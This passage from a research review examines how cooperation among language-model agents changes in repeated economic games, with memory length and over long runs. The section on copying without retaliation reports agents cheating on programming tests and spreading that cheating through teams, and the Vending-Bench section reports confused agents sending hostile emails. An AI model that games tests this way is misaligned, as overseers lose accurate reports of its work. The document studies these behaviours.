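| Player | Average change per round (tokens) | Contribution in round 10 (tokens) |
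|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | +0.24 | 9.8 |
| 1.5B | +0.13 | 13.0 |
| 3B | +0.19 | 11.5 |
| 7B | +0.13 | 15.6 |
| 14B | +0.16 | 12.5 |
| 32B | +0.15 | 8.0 |
| People | −0.91 | 3.0 |

Contributions fell in only a few combinations, all of them using the 3B model with a prompt that described the players as competitors. Even in those, the steepest fall was 0.63 tokens a round.

The models' contributions do depend partly on what others give. Teo asked the models how much they would contribute if the other three each gave 0, 2 and so on up to 20 tokens. For each extra token from the others, the 32B model gave between 0.47 and 0.70 tokens more, depending on the temperature, which is close to the 0.5 to 0.7 that Teo cites for human conditional cooperators. The 1.5B model gave only 0.12 to 0.23 more. Teo concludes that the largest model responds to others much as humans do but doesn't revise its expectations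 during the game.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a conditional cooperator's contributions need not fall. If everyone in a group follows the rule

contribution = a + b × others' average

contributions settle at a/(1−b). Fischbacher and Gächter's students had a = 0.96 and b = 0.43, which gives 1.7 tokens, so contributions that start near 10 have a long way to fall. An agent with b = 0.55 and a = 3.6 would settle at 8 tokens, about where the 32B model ended. It could update its expectations after every round and its contributions would still look flat. Teo reports b but not a, so the flat contributions show that the human decline is missing without showing why.

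### The kind of game and the position in it

Teo's explanation is that models respond to the type of game and ignore their position in it. It draws on level-k theory, in which a level-0 player chooses without thinking about the others, a level-1 player gives the best reply to level-0 players, and so on. On this account, training associates each type of game with a level, which the model retrieves when it recognises the type and uses for the whole game.

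Part of the evidence comes from a guessing game in which players pick a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players average 50, a level-1 player picks 33 and a level-2 player picks 22. Larger models generally picked lower numbers, though the 3B and 32B models were exceptions. The 32B model answered 44.44, or two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, at every temperature. It could have memorized that answer, but it would also give the same answer each time if it repeated a fixed calculation.

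The more direct evidence comes from the public goods game. Teo told some agents that the game would last ten rounds and others that it had no fixed end and an 80% chance of continuing after each round. The instruction-trained 32B model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens when the game had no fixed end, depending on the temperature. Smaller models, and models without instruction training, contributed about the same in both cases.

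The model gave less in the fixed game than in the game with an 80% chance of continuing, but this doesn't seem to come from reasoning about the future. The game with an 80% chance of continuing lasts five rounds on average, so at the start a player could expect four more rounds, compared with nine in the fixed game. If the model had simply valued future rounds, it would have given more in the fixed game. Backward induction could explain why it gave less, but that reasoning starts from defection in the last round. When Teo added a sentence saying that this was the final round, the 32B model still contributed its usual amount at four of the five temperatures. Teo treats the exception as noise.

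The model therefore seems to have associated indefinite games with more cooperation, without drawing the simplest conclusion from a definite end. This fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that the two Claude models cooperated more when the prompt described a single round as a game with a random ending.

The last-round test has a weakness, though. Teo's sample prompt describes a ten-round task, lists the results of two rounds, and then announces the final round. If the agents received it in that form, the announcement contradicted the rest of the prompt. Teo also told the models to reply with only an amount, which left them little room to reason. He acknowledges that Affonso's larger models defected in the last round, and suggests that backward induction may appear only in models larger than those he tested.

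### Human openings without the human decline

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve open models from several families, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. They played the same public goods game, among others, usually 30 times each. The human benchmarks were contributions of 50% of the endowment in round 1 and 15% in round 10. To count as a match, a model's average had to lie within 10 percentage points of the benchmark, allowing for sampling error. Eleven models completed enough games:

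| Player | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Human benchmark | 50% | 15% |
| Simulated conditional cooperators | 48% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 48% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 50% | 89% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50% | 99% |
| Phi-3 mini | 53% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B | 54% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 97% |

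Eight of the eleven models matched human contributions in the first round, but none did in the last. Seven raised their contributions and three kept them the same. Only Qwen3-32B lowered its contributions, as people do, but it was one of the three models that had started far from the human figure.

The matches with people in round 1 may not mean much either. Half the endowment is an obvious choice, and Qwen3-14B gave that amount in round 1 of every game. An agent that always gives half will match people at the start, whatever its reasons.

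The simulated conditional cooperators are the most useful row in the table because they are simple programs whose contributions, in the same environment, fell much as people's do. The game therefore allows a decline, and a program can produce one without understanding the payoffs. Bin Tareaf also ran a reinforcement learner, whose contributions fell by only 3 percentage points, though ten rounds is a short time in which to learn from earnings alone.

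The models did no better when Bin Tareaf let agents pay to reduce one another's earnings. The threat of such punishment usually raises contributions among people, but it significantly lowered last-round contributions in four of the nine models for which he could make the comparison, by as much as 53% of the endowment. Contributions fell most in the models that punished most. Low final contributions in a group of agents can therefore result from allowing punishment.

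Cooperation among language models does sometimes decline much as it does among people. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, used language models to repeat a large human experiment in which each player faced a prisoner's dilemma with several neighbours at once. Of nine open models, they chose Llama 4 for closer study because its average cooperation was closest to people's. Its cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as people's had.

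The resemblance did not extend to individual choices. In the human experiment, people were more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had just done so, whether they had last cooperated or defected. On a regular grid, Llama 4 agents that had just defected became less likely to cooperate as more of their neighbours cooperated. The agents also differed from one another much less than people do. A human-looking curve can therefore come from rules that people don't follow, as it did here in the best match out of nine.

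### An ending with nothing to gain

In the ordinary dilemma, an agent that calculates and an agent that remembers both defect in the last round. Bin Tareaf separated them by changing the payoffs so that cooperating was the better choice in every round, whatever the other player did. With invented numbers, such a game could look like this:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 2 |
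| Player defects | 2 | 1 |

Cooperating now earns 1 point more in either column. Backward induction still works, but it gives the opposite answer: both players cooperate in round 10 because it pays more, and for the same reason in every earlier round. The two accounts therefore disagree about the last round:

| | Last round, ordinary payoffs | Last round, changed payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon reasoning | Defect | Cooperate |
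| Remembered ending | Defect | Defect |

With the changed payoffs, Qwen3-32B never defected in rounds 1 to 9 and defected in 32% of last rounds. It can't have been retaliating, because it was playing against itself and neither copy had defected earlier. Careless errors or a gradual loss of coherence are unlikely to produce nine rounds without a defection followed by a jump to 32%. Something about the last round other than the payoffs in the prompt led the model to defect.

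In the ordinary game, Qwen3-32B cooperated in 95% of its choices. Even if the other 5% all came in round 10, it defected in only about half of its last rounds. Removing every reason to defect at the end therefore left well over half of the end-game effect in place.

The result doesn't show what the model remembered. It may have linked last rounds with defection, or it may have mistaken the game for an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, assumed the usual payoffs and reasoned correctly from those.

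Some evidence suggests that models make this kind of mistake. *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in a repeated dilemma with flipped payoffs, Mistral-Nemo still cooperated in every first round. GPT-4o defected in 70% of first rounds when it answered directly. When it reasoned first, it recognised the prisoner's dilemma without being given the name, and tended to cooperate as if the usual payoffs applied. These results cover only opening moves, so they are not evidence about endings, but they show that written reasoning can start from a remembered game.

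Qwen3-32B was not typical. Bin Tareaf reports last-round defection without any incentive in three of the ten models he could check. That count may overstate how common remembered endings are, because a model that defects throughout also defects in the last round. Qwen3-32B cooperated fully until round 9, which is much stronger evidence of a remembered ending than the count is.

### How much do models copy from known experiments?

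The suspicion that models reproduce familiar experiments arose in a dispute about a different game. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had shown that groups of agents can settle on a shared name for something by playing repeatedly in pairs. Barrie and Törnberg objected in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) that the agents might recognise the game and repeat the known result. Ashery and colleagues argued in their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that recognising a game doesn't prove that a model copies its usual outcome, and pointed out that models play the prisoner's dilemma differently from typical people.

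The flat contributions support the reply, because models that simply reproduced published findings should have reproduced the decline in public goods games, one of the best-known results in experimental economics. Bin Tareaf also found that whether a model could name a game did not predict how it played. If models do copy, they copy only parts of the pattern, perhaps an opening contribution of half the endowment or a defection at the end, but not the decline in between.

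Bin Tareaf's version of the naming game shows that a test for memory can mislead. Every agent saw the same ten names in the same order, and five models agreed on a name in all of their first twenty interactions, as if they already knew the outcome. When each agent got the list in a different order, those models needed 75 to 129 interactions to establish a shared name, where 50 had been enough before. The 32% figure comes from one model and one set of prompts, and swapping the order of the two actions in the ordinary dilemma lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. The changed-payoff test is therefore worth repeating with other wordings before anyone relies on the exact number.

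### Endings in larger models

A remembered ending is not confined to the smallest models. In the game from *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, six players start with 40 units each and give 0, 2 or 4 a round. If the pool holds less than 120 after ten rounds, they may lose everything they have kept. The table shows how often each model gave nothing, depending on the state of the pool:

| Model | Round 10, own 2 units needed | Round 10, 2 units from each of the others enough | Round 10, target already reached | Rounds 7–9, target already reached |
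|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 13% | 92% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0% | 9% | 94% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0% | 4% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93% | 93% | 80% | 1% |

Once the pool is full, further contributions are wasted. In rounds 7 to 9, Qwen3-235B almost always kept giving after the pool was full, yet in round 10 it usually stopped whether the pool was full or not. GPT-5.6 Luna, by contrast, stopped whenever the pool was full. When it stopped before the pool was full, the others could mostly still fill it.

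Skipping a needed payment is expensive. A player who has given 2 units in each of nine rounds has 22 left. If the others pay, giving 2 more secures the remaining 20, while keeping the 2 leaves an average of 2.2 when the risk of disaster is 90%.

When Qwen3-235B played with five scripted partners who had given 2 units every round, it also gave 2 for nine rounds and then nothing. Nothing in that record suggested that the partners were about to stop. This counts against the explanation that the model skipped with its own copies because it predicted that they would skip too, which would have wasted its contribution. How often it skipped varied widely with the wording of the prompt, so it was hardly following a fixed rule.

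Agents that track the game closely can also make their group miss its target by contributing too little at the end. Six copies of GPT-5.6 Luna reached the target in 92% of 99 games when they were exactly on schedule before the last round and every payment mattered. When they were slightly ahead of schedule, they succeeded in only 27% of 26 games, because too many of them left the payment to the others.

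Training in reasoning may help a model follow the payoffs it is given. Bin Tareaf tested one model trained this way, R1-Distill, in the ultimatum game, where one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. In his altered version, rejecting gave the second player a guaranteed 40 points. R1-Distill rejected offers up to 37 in more than 95% of cases and accepted those of 40 or more, and it was the only model to follow the payoffs in this way. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, so its cut-off was near a third of the total, where people are often said to start refusing.

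### What flat contributions imply for longer runs

When an agent's cooperation falls late in a long run, the short games give little support for the explanation that it has learned what people learn, that cooperating costs money or that others will not do their share. In people, the decline is visible within the first few rounds. If an agent contributes a steady 10 tokens through every ten-round game and its contributions drop after round 150 of a long one, this kind of learning is an unlikely cause, because its effect should have appeared much earlier.

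Slow learning from payoffs is harder to rule out. The reinforcement learner that lost 3 percentage points in ten rounds would lose 30 in a hundred rounds at the same pace, and a ten-round experiment could easily miss the start of such a trend. Most of the models in these studies moved in the opposite direction, but ten rounds are too few to show whether they would have continued.

Both studies also used small models, none larger than 32B parameters, and Bin Tareaf switched off the optional reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models. The best models of December 2026 are far more capable and usually reason before they answer. This could matter a great deal, because just asking Qwen3-8B to think step by step lowered its cooperation in the dilemma by 99 percentage points.

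Contributions from older reasoning models can decline even in a short game. When o1-mini's contributions fell to zero in the games that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran, arguments based on free-riding and equilibrium play appeared much more often in its explanations than in those of the models whose contributions rose. This suggests that the decline came more from calculation than from disappointment. A short game played by the same model, with the same prompt and reasoning settings, is therefore the right baseline for judging a late fall in a long run.

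## When the record of past play lowers cooperation

An agent that cooperates steadily in a short game may stop in a long one, because its context holds a growing record of past behaviour to react to. If its partner defects, the agent keeps seeing that defection until it drops out of the record. If the agent defects in response, the two defections can prompt a third. Cooperation can fall this way even when both agents understand the game and don't know which round is last.

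Language models reacted strongly to single defections early on. According to *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 often defected, especially once the other agent had done so.

A longer record gives such an agent more reasons to defect. If two agents each defect by accident in 1% of rounds, a record of the last two rounds contains at least one accident about 4% of the time (1 − 0.99⁴), and a record of the last 80 rounds about 80% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁶⁰). But an agent that judges its partner by average behaviour should become more forgiving as the record grows, since one defection makes up half of a two-round record and about 1% of an 80-round one. Only an experiment can show which effect is stronger.

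### Cooperation with longer records

Liu and colleagues ran this experiment with seven open models, in games where all the agents were copies of the same model. The agents explained their reasoning before each choice, and the prompt asked them to maximise their long-run payoff. Besides the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game, they played two other games:

- In the traveler's dilemma, each player claims 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. Players who make the same claim receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower claim, plus 2 points for the player who made it and minus 2 for the other. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation.
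- In the trust game, two cooperators earn 10 points each and two defectors earn 4 each. One player can earn 20 by defecting against a cooperator, but the payoffs differ between the two roles.

The table shows how often the agents cooperated in seven of the 28 combinations of model and game, depending on how many past rounds they could see:

| Model and game | None | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
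|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 92% | 36% | 23% | 21% |
| Mistral 7B, prisoner's dilemma | 82% | 97% | 94% | 96% | 85% |
| Llama 4 Scout, public goods | 4% | 83% | 71% | 63% | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, public goods | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveler's dilemma | 26% | 89% | 50% | 35% | 8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3% | 93% | 99% | 58% | 7% |
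| Llama 3.3 70B, trust game | 0% | 51% | 47% | 33% | 7% |

A short record of past play raised cooperation in almost all of the 28 combinations, since agents with no record cannot reciprocate. Longer records then lowered cooperation in 18 of them, a pattern that Liu and colleagues call the memory curse. In those 18, cooperation fell by 3 to 85 percentage points as the visible record grew from 2 to 80 rounds, and 15 of the falls exceeded 20 points.

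In the prisoner's dilemma, only two of the seven models cooperated less with longer records. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate fell from 92.1% to 20.6%, with most of the drop between three visible rounds (84.9%) and five (36.2%). The other five models cooperated in nearly every round once they could see any history.

Liu and colleagues call such combinations immune, but the experiments may not have tested this. If copies of a model never defect, the record contains no defections for them to react to. The models' explanations often mention defection, but an agent can mention it when weighing its options as well as when describing past play. To find out whether these models forgive, an experimenter would have to put real or invented defections into their records.

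In the traveler's dilemma, the cooperation rate also exaggerates some of the falls. Qwen2.5-Coder's cooperation rate fell from 89% to 8%, but its earnings fell only from 4.85 to 3.97 points a round, because the agents had mostly settled on claims of 4.

A longer record can also raise cooperation. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) reports 100-round prisoner's dilemmas in which Llama 2 began defecting consistently after five to ten rounds. It returned to full cooperation after about round 50 when it could see the full history, but kept defecting when it could see only the last ten rounds. The length of the record made no difference to Llama 3 or GPT-3.5.

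### How many rounds the agents played

The agents in Liu and colleagues' study evidently played all 500 rounds of every game. With a 99% chance of continuing after each round, the games should have lasted about 100 rounds on average, and fewer than one in a hundred should have reached the limit of 500. But the study collected 378,000 written explanations, exactly the number that seven models, four games, nine record lengths and three runs of 500 rounds would produce at one explanation per round.

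The prompt mentioned only the 99% chance of continuing, so the agents had no last round from which to reason backwards. The prisoner's dilemma gave 300 points for defecting against a cooperator, 200 each for mutual cooperation and 100 each for mutual defection. With these payoffs, cooperation was again worthwhile if the chance of continuing was at least 50%, so the agents had a strong reason to protect future cooperation.

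These results compare runs in which the agents could see different records of past play, rather than early rounds with late ones. The longest record stops growing after round 80, so its length cannot explain a change in round 300.

Liu and colleagues report the agents' earnings in two ways, and comparing them gives a hint of how earnings changed over time. One is a plain average over all rounds. The other gives each round 1% less weight than the one before, so the first 100 rounds count for about 64% of the total instead of 20%. With an 80-round record, GPT-OSS-20B's weighted average in the prisoner's dilemma was 134 points and its plain average was 114, so it must have earned more early in the run. With a two-round record, the averages were 193 and 189, so earnings declined much less. Gemma 3 12B also earned more early on in the trust game with the long record, but it earned more later in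 the traveler's dilemma.

If the record of past play drives the decline in cooperation, the timing of the decline should depend on when defections start. Cooperation could break down in round 10 among some agents, and in round 201 among others that had cooperated without a lapse until then.

### Replacing old rounds with invented cooperation

A longer record also makes the prompt longer, which might itself affect the agents. To separate the two, Liu and colleagues kept the record in the trust game at 80 rounds, but replaced the older rounds with invented ones in which both players had cooperated. The agents' cooperation rates were:

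| Model | Ordinary 2-round record | 78 invented, 2 real | 70 invented, 10 real | 40 invented, 40 real | 80 real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 51% | 84% | 46% | 11% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 29% | 36% | 26% | 13% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51% | 97% | 66% | 32% | 7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45% | 88% | 71% | 12% | 2% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 45% | 33% | 29% | 35% |

All five models cooperated more with a record of 78 invented rounds than with one of 80 real rounds. The records were about the same length, so their content clearly matters. Length may also lower cooperation, but nobody compared short and long records with the same proportion of defections.

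The invented rounds also did more than remove old defections. Cooperation rose 8 to 47 percentage points above its level with an ordinary two-round record, whereas removing the defections alone should have returned it to roughly that level. Seventy-eight rounds of mutual cooperation suggest that the partner is trustworthy, but they also give the model 78 examples of cooperative choices to continue, so part of the recovery may be imitation.

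Agents show signs of imitation in ordinary play too. In round 500 of one public goods game, GPT-OSS-20B's explanation only restated that all three agents had defected in the previous round, then repeated that choice. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes a related problem in agents that look up records of earlier tasks as examples. A faulty record can lead to a faulty attempt, and if the agent stores that attempt too, the error spreads to later tasks.

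An experiment with the traveler's dilemma gives better evidence that defections in the record lower cooperation. Liu and colleagues again left two real rounds in an 80-round record, but this time the invented rounds showed either only full cooperation or a mixture of full cooperation and full defection. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 42% of the time with the purely cooperative record and 3% with the mixed one. With an ordinary two-round record, it also cooperated 42% of the time. Mistral 7B fell from 52% with the cooperative record to 29% with the mixed one. Gemma 3 fell only from 99% to 94%, and the two Llama models stayed near 100%.

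### Pairing a long record with a short one

Liu and colleagues also paired agents that could see 80 rounds of past play with copies that could see only two. In the trust game, the agent with the longer record cooperated less in all five models tested. Llama 4 Scout cooperated in 4% of rounds with the long record and 32% with the short one, and Mistral 7B in 31% and 41%. The long-record agents had the more cooperative partners, so worse treatment does not explain their lower cooperation.

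The agent with the short record was always Player 1. The payoffs in this game depend on the player's role, so part of the gap could come from the role instead of the record.

In the public goods game, where everyone has the same payoffs, groups had one short-record agent and two long-record agents. The short-record agent cooperated more often than the long-record agents by 33 percentage points for GPT-OSS-20B, 22 for Mistral and 5 for Gemma. There was almost no gap for the two Llama models.

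Liu and colleagues conclude that even one agent with a long memory spreads distrust through a group. Their results support this for three of the five models. The exceptions are Llama 3.3, which cooperated almost completely in every group, and Llama 4 Scout. In groups of three Llama 4 Scout agents, the cooperation rate was 83% when no agent had a long record of past play, 89% when one did, 90% when two did and 46% when all three did. The three runs behind the 46% figure varied widely, so chance may explain some of this pattern.

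### Reasoning about the past

As the record grew, the agents' explanations contained fewer words about cooperation but no more about betrayal and risk. Between 2 and 80 visible rounds, GPT-OSS-20B's use of cooperative words such as "trust" and "mutual" fell from 36 to 15 per thousand, while its use of defensive words fell slightly, from 14 to 13. Liu and colleagues infer that agents stop thinking about future cooperation rather than become more vindictive. However, an agent that has already settled on defection will also write less about cooperation, so the counts cannot show whether the change in thinking came before the defection.

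Liu and colleagues then told agents to give their choice without explaining it. With 80 visible rounds, cooperation was higher without written reasoning in 17 of the 28 combinations, lower in four and unchanged in seven. The largest difference was in Llama 3.3, which cooperated in all rounds of the trust game without reasoning and in 7% with it. Writing about the record may draw the model's attention to old defections and produce reasons to retaliate.

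A model that answers without reasoning may also just repeat the same choice. At nearly every record length, Gemma 3 without reasoning cooperated in every round of the traveler's dilemma and in no round of the public goods game. Because its choices were insensitive to the record, its cooperation in the traveler's dilemma need not mean that it was forgiving.

The exception in Gemma's results is suspicious. In the public goods game, its cooperation jumped from 0% with two visible rounds to 79% with three, then returned to 0% with five. Several other models show similar jumps at three rounds, to near their rates with written reasoning. Some of the three-round runs may have mistakenly included written reasoning.

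The decline can occur without written explanations. When GPT-OSS-20B was told to give only its choice in the prisoner's dilemma, its cooperation still fell from 97% with two visible rounds to 25% with eighty. However, OpenAI trained this model to reason before answering, so it may still have reasoned before choosing.

### Training an agent to look ahead

To test whether thinking about the future protects cooperation, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 1,751 explanations from the public goods game. They selected explanations that discussed long-term consequences, without filtering by the choice that followed. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Cooperation before and after training was:

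| Game | 2 rounds visible: before → after | 80 rounds visible: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 97% → 100% | 85% → 100% |
| Public goods | 75% → 100% | 50% → 100% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 25% → 71% | 17% → 96% |
| Trust game | 38% → 92% | 35% → 100% |

The training nearly eliminated the decline, but 98% of the selected explanations ended in cooperation, so the model could have learned to cooperate without learning to think ahead. Its large gains with a two-round record fit this simpler interpretation, because such a short record contains little history to overcome.

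Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point to improvement in games that were not part of the training. The most convincing evidence comes from the traveler's dilemma, where the model had to choose A3 to cooperate, whereas cooperation in the training examples was always labelled A0. In some runs of that game, however, the trained agents still fell to low claims. The results from the other two games are weaker evidence because their published rules also use A0 for cooperation.

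The trained agents also played only against copies of themselves, and once both cooperate in every round, there are no defections to forgive. A fairer test would give the trained model a record full of defections and compare it with a model trained on cooperative choices paired with other kinds of explanations.

### Limited memory in people

Liu and colleagues compare the decline in their agents with grudges in people, citing *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). In the experiment, 368 students in Beijing played 150 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in groups of eight. Each round paired them with a random, anonymous member of their group. Depending on the session, the screen showed the choices from their last zero to four meetings with that partner, which was all they could know about the partner's past.

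Cooperation began at about 50%. It fell to about 10% among students who saw no past meetings, but ended above 50% in all the other sessions. It was highest, at about 60%, when students saw two past meetings, and significantly lower when they saw four.

To explain the peak, Ma and colleagues propose that longer records have two opposing effects. Most of the students were conditional cooperators, and a partner's defections lowered their cooperation more than a partner's cooperation raised it. But a long record without defections made people more confident and less likely to betray their partner. With L visible meetings, the fitted model is

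chance of cooperating = (partner's share of cooperative choices)^(0.097L) × (1 − 0.3^L)

The chance of cooperation rises from 91% with two visible meetings to 99% with four if the partner has always cooperated, but falls from 80% to 76% if the partner has cooperated half the time. A longer record therefore strengthens good relationships and makes damaged ones harder to repair. This would also explain why longer records did not lower cooperation among language models that never defected.

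The comparison with people covers only short records. Participants in this experiment saw at most four past meetings, and those who saw four still cooperated more than half the time. The experiment shows that people weigh old defections heavily, but it does not show that 80 rounds of history would overwhelm them.

### Copying without retaliation

In a two-player dilemma, an agent that defects after its partner defects may be retaliating or imitating. Coding tasks can separate these motives because a teammate's cheating does not harm the agent, so the agent has no reason to retaliate.

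Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade cheating by writing code just to pass that test. In teams whose members could see each other's earlier work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. When Vaid planted a single accepted cheat in the record, cheating rose from 44% to 96% in GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1.

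Agents seem to have taken the mark of acceptance partly as permission to cheat. When a note added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying of the same code fell from 96% to 68%. But the code also showed agents how to pass a test that every correct program failed, which may be why so many still copied it. In another experiment, 34% of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected. An agent in a prisoner's dilemma already knows how to defect, so a partner's example could make defection seem permitted but would not teach the agent how to do it.

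Much of the effect stayed within the agent's context. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, even though those problems came with empty records. The rate was 32% for agents whose earlier record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

Copying can also lower cooperation gradually. Vaid placed one persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, even though no label marked the cheats as accepted. On the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

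The effect also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat, and never copied one. This is direct evidence that a model can resist a bad example in its record. The uninterrupted cooperators in Liu and colleagues' study couldn't provide such evidence because they had no bad example to resist.

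## Deterioration of the agent over a long run

An agent's cooperation can also change late in a run because the agent is getting worse at the whole task. This is called coherence decay, and it shows when the agent misjudges its own position (for example, how much money it has), repeats an action that achieves nothing, forgets what it agreed to do, or sends replies that the experimenter's program cannot carry out.

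The errors also occur in tasks that involve no other player, such as counting stock. An agent that cheats its partners for strategic reasons would still have no reason to miscount its own goods, so these errors are a useful sign of deterioration.

### How losing track changes cooperation

Forgetting can lower cooperation or raise it. An agent that forgets its promise to share a cost will not pay, and one that wrongly concludes that a partner has cheated may retaliate. But an agent that forgets a real defection may start cooperating again, and one that loses count of the rounds may cooperate through the last one. Coherence decay could therefore hide an end-game effect or be mistaken for one.

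The agent may also start to choose at random. If it does so in a share e of rounds, and otherwise cooperates at its usual rate p, its cooperation rate becomes

(1 − e)p + e/2

With e = 50%, an agent that usually cooperates 90% of the time drops to 70%, while one that usually cooperates 10% of the time rises to 30%. Because random errors pull cooperation towards 50%, they could take it from 85% to 10%, as in the invented 30-round dilemma, only if the agents also answered each other's errors with deliberate defections.

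The effect of an unreadable reply on the results depends on how the experimenter's program handles it. If the program records the reply as a defection, a confused agent looks selfish. If it repeats the agent's previous move, the same agent looks steady. If it discards the game, the average leaves out confused agents. In a public goods game, an agent that stops acting contributes nothing, just as a free rider would.

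### Running a vending machine in 2025

The best-known examples of coherence decay come from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), in which language models ran a simulated vending machine business, starting with $500 and paying a daily fee of $2. The agent had to find suppliers, order products by email, instruct a second agent to stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Another language model wrote the suppliers' replies, and a formula based on price, weather and day of the week determined sales.

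Each step was easy, but a run could last up to 2,000 messages. It ended early if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The agent saw only the latest 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of its history, though it could save notes and reread them later. Backlund and Petersson planned five runs per model and had one person do the task for five hours. The last two columns below give averages in simulated days.

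| Player | Average final net worth | Worst run | Sales stopped after | Context full after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 days | 51 days |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 days | 52 days |
| Person | $844 | $844 | Did not stop (67-day run) | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 days | 33 days |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 days | 57 days |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 days | 9 days |
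| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 days | 32 days |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 days | 47 days |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 days | 50 days |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 days | 111 days |

Most breakdowns began when the agent tried to stock the machine too early. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that day the agent told its assistant to stock the goods. They often arrived later in the day, so the assistant reported an error. Many agents then treated the missing goods as a crisis and tried to solve it, instead of checking again in the afternoon as a person would have.

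In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote to executives who did not exist, announced that the business had closed, and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. In its worst run, o3-mini described its next action in plain words instead of using the required format, so nothing happened for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money.

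A confused agent can seem to have turned against its partner. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before a delivery came, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. The supplier had done what it promised, but the agent emailed it every day, shortening its deadline for legal action from 30 days to one second. A researcher who read only the late emails would think the agent had become hostile.

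Agents sometimes recovered from breakdowns. Early in one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that its business had failed, and it did nothing useful for hundreds of messages. It then inferred from the date of an email that the products had arrived after it tried to stock them, and it resumed selling. New text in the context can be enough to return a model to its task.

These failures were mostly abrupt and came at very different times. Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days, while its best run went well to the end. As in the invented dilemma, a smooth decline in the average over such runs would be poor evidence that individual agents deteriorate slowly.

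### Does a full context cause the failures?

Backlund and Petersson doubted that long inputs were the whole explanation. Across the nine models, they found a correlation of only 0.167 between the day the context filled up and the day sales stopped.

That number depends almost entirely on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling 86 days before its context was full. The correlation among the other eight is 0.81. Gemini 2.0 Pro's average and worst results are identical, so its row probably represents a single run.

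The higher figure doesn't prove that full contexts cause failure either. An agent that sends many messages a day fills its context and reaches the limit of 2,000 messages in fewer days, so both dates would come early because of its message rate rather than confusion.

The gap between the day a model stopped selling and the day its context filled is more informative. Sonnet stopped an average of 51 days after its context filled, when its input was no longer growing, while Haiku stopped 24 days before. A full context can still do harm, because each new message pushes out an old one and the agent may lose track of an order it has placed.

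Backlund and Petersson tested memory directly by running GPT-4o mini with contexts of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. The agents with more memory earned less, whereas the largest context should have worked best if forgetting were the main problem. The evidence is modest because it comes from one small model, with five runs per setting and wide variation between runs. It suggests that extra history can distract an agent at least as much as it helps.

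### Long runs in 2026

These breakdowns occurred in models from 2024 and early 2025. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder version in which suppliers may cheat or go out of business and customers may demand refunds. A run covers a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. On the September 2026 leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra ended the year with an average of $15,515 and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Andon Labs reports that the best models keep using their tools at a constant rate throughout the year, with no sign of deterioration.

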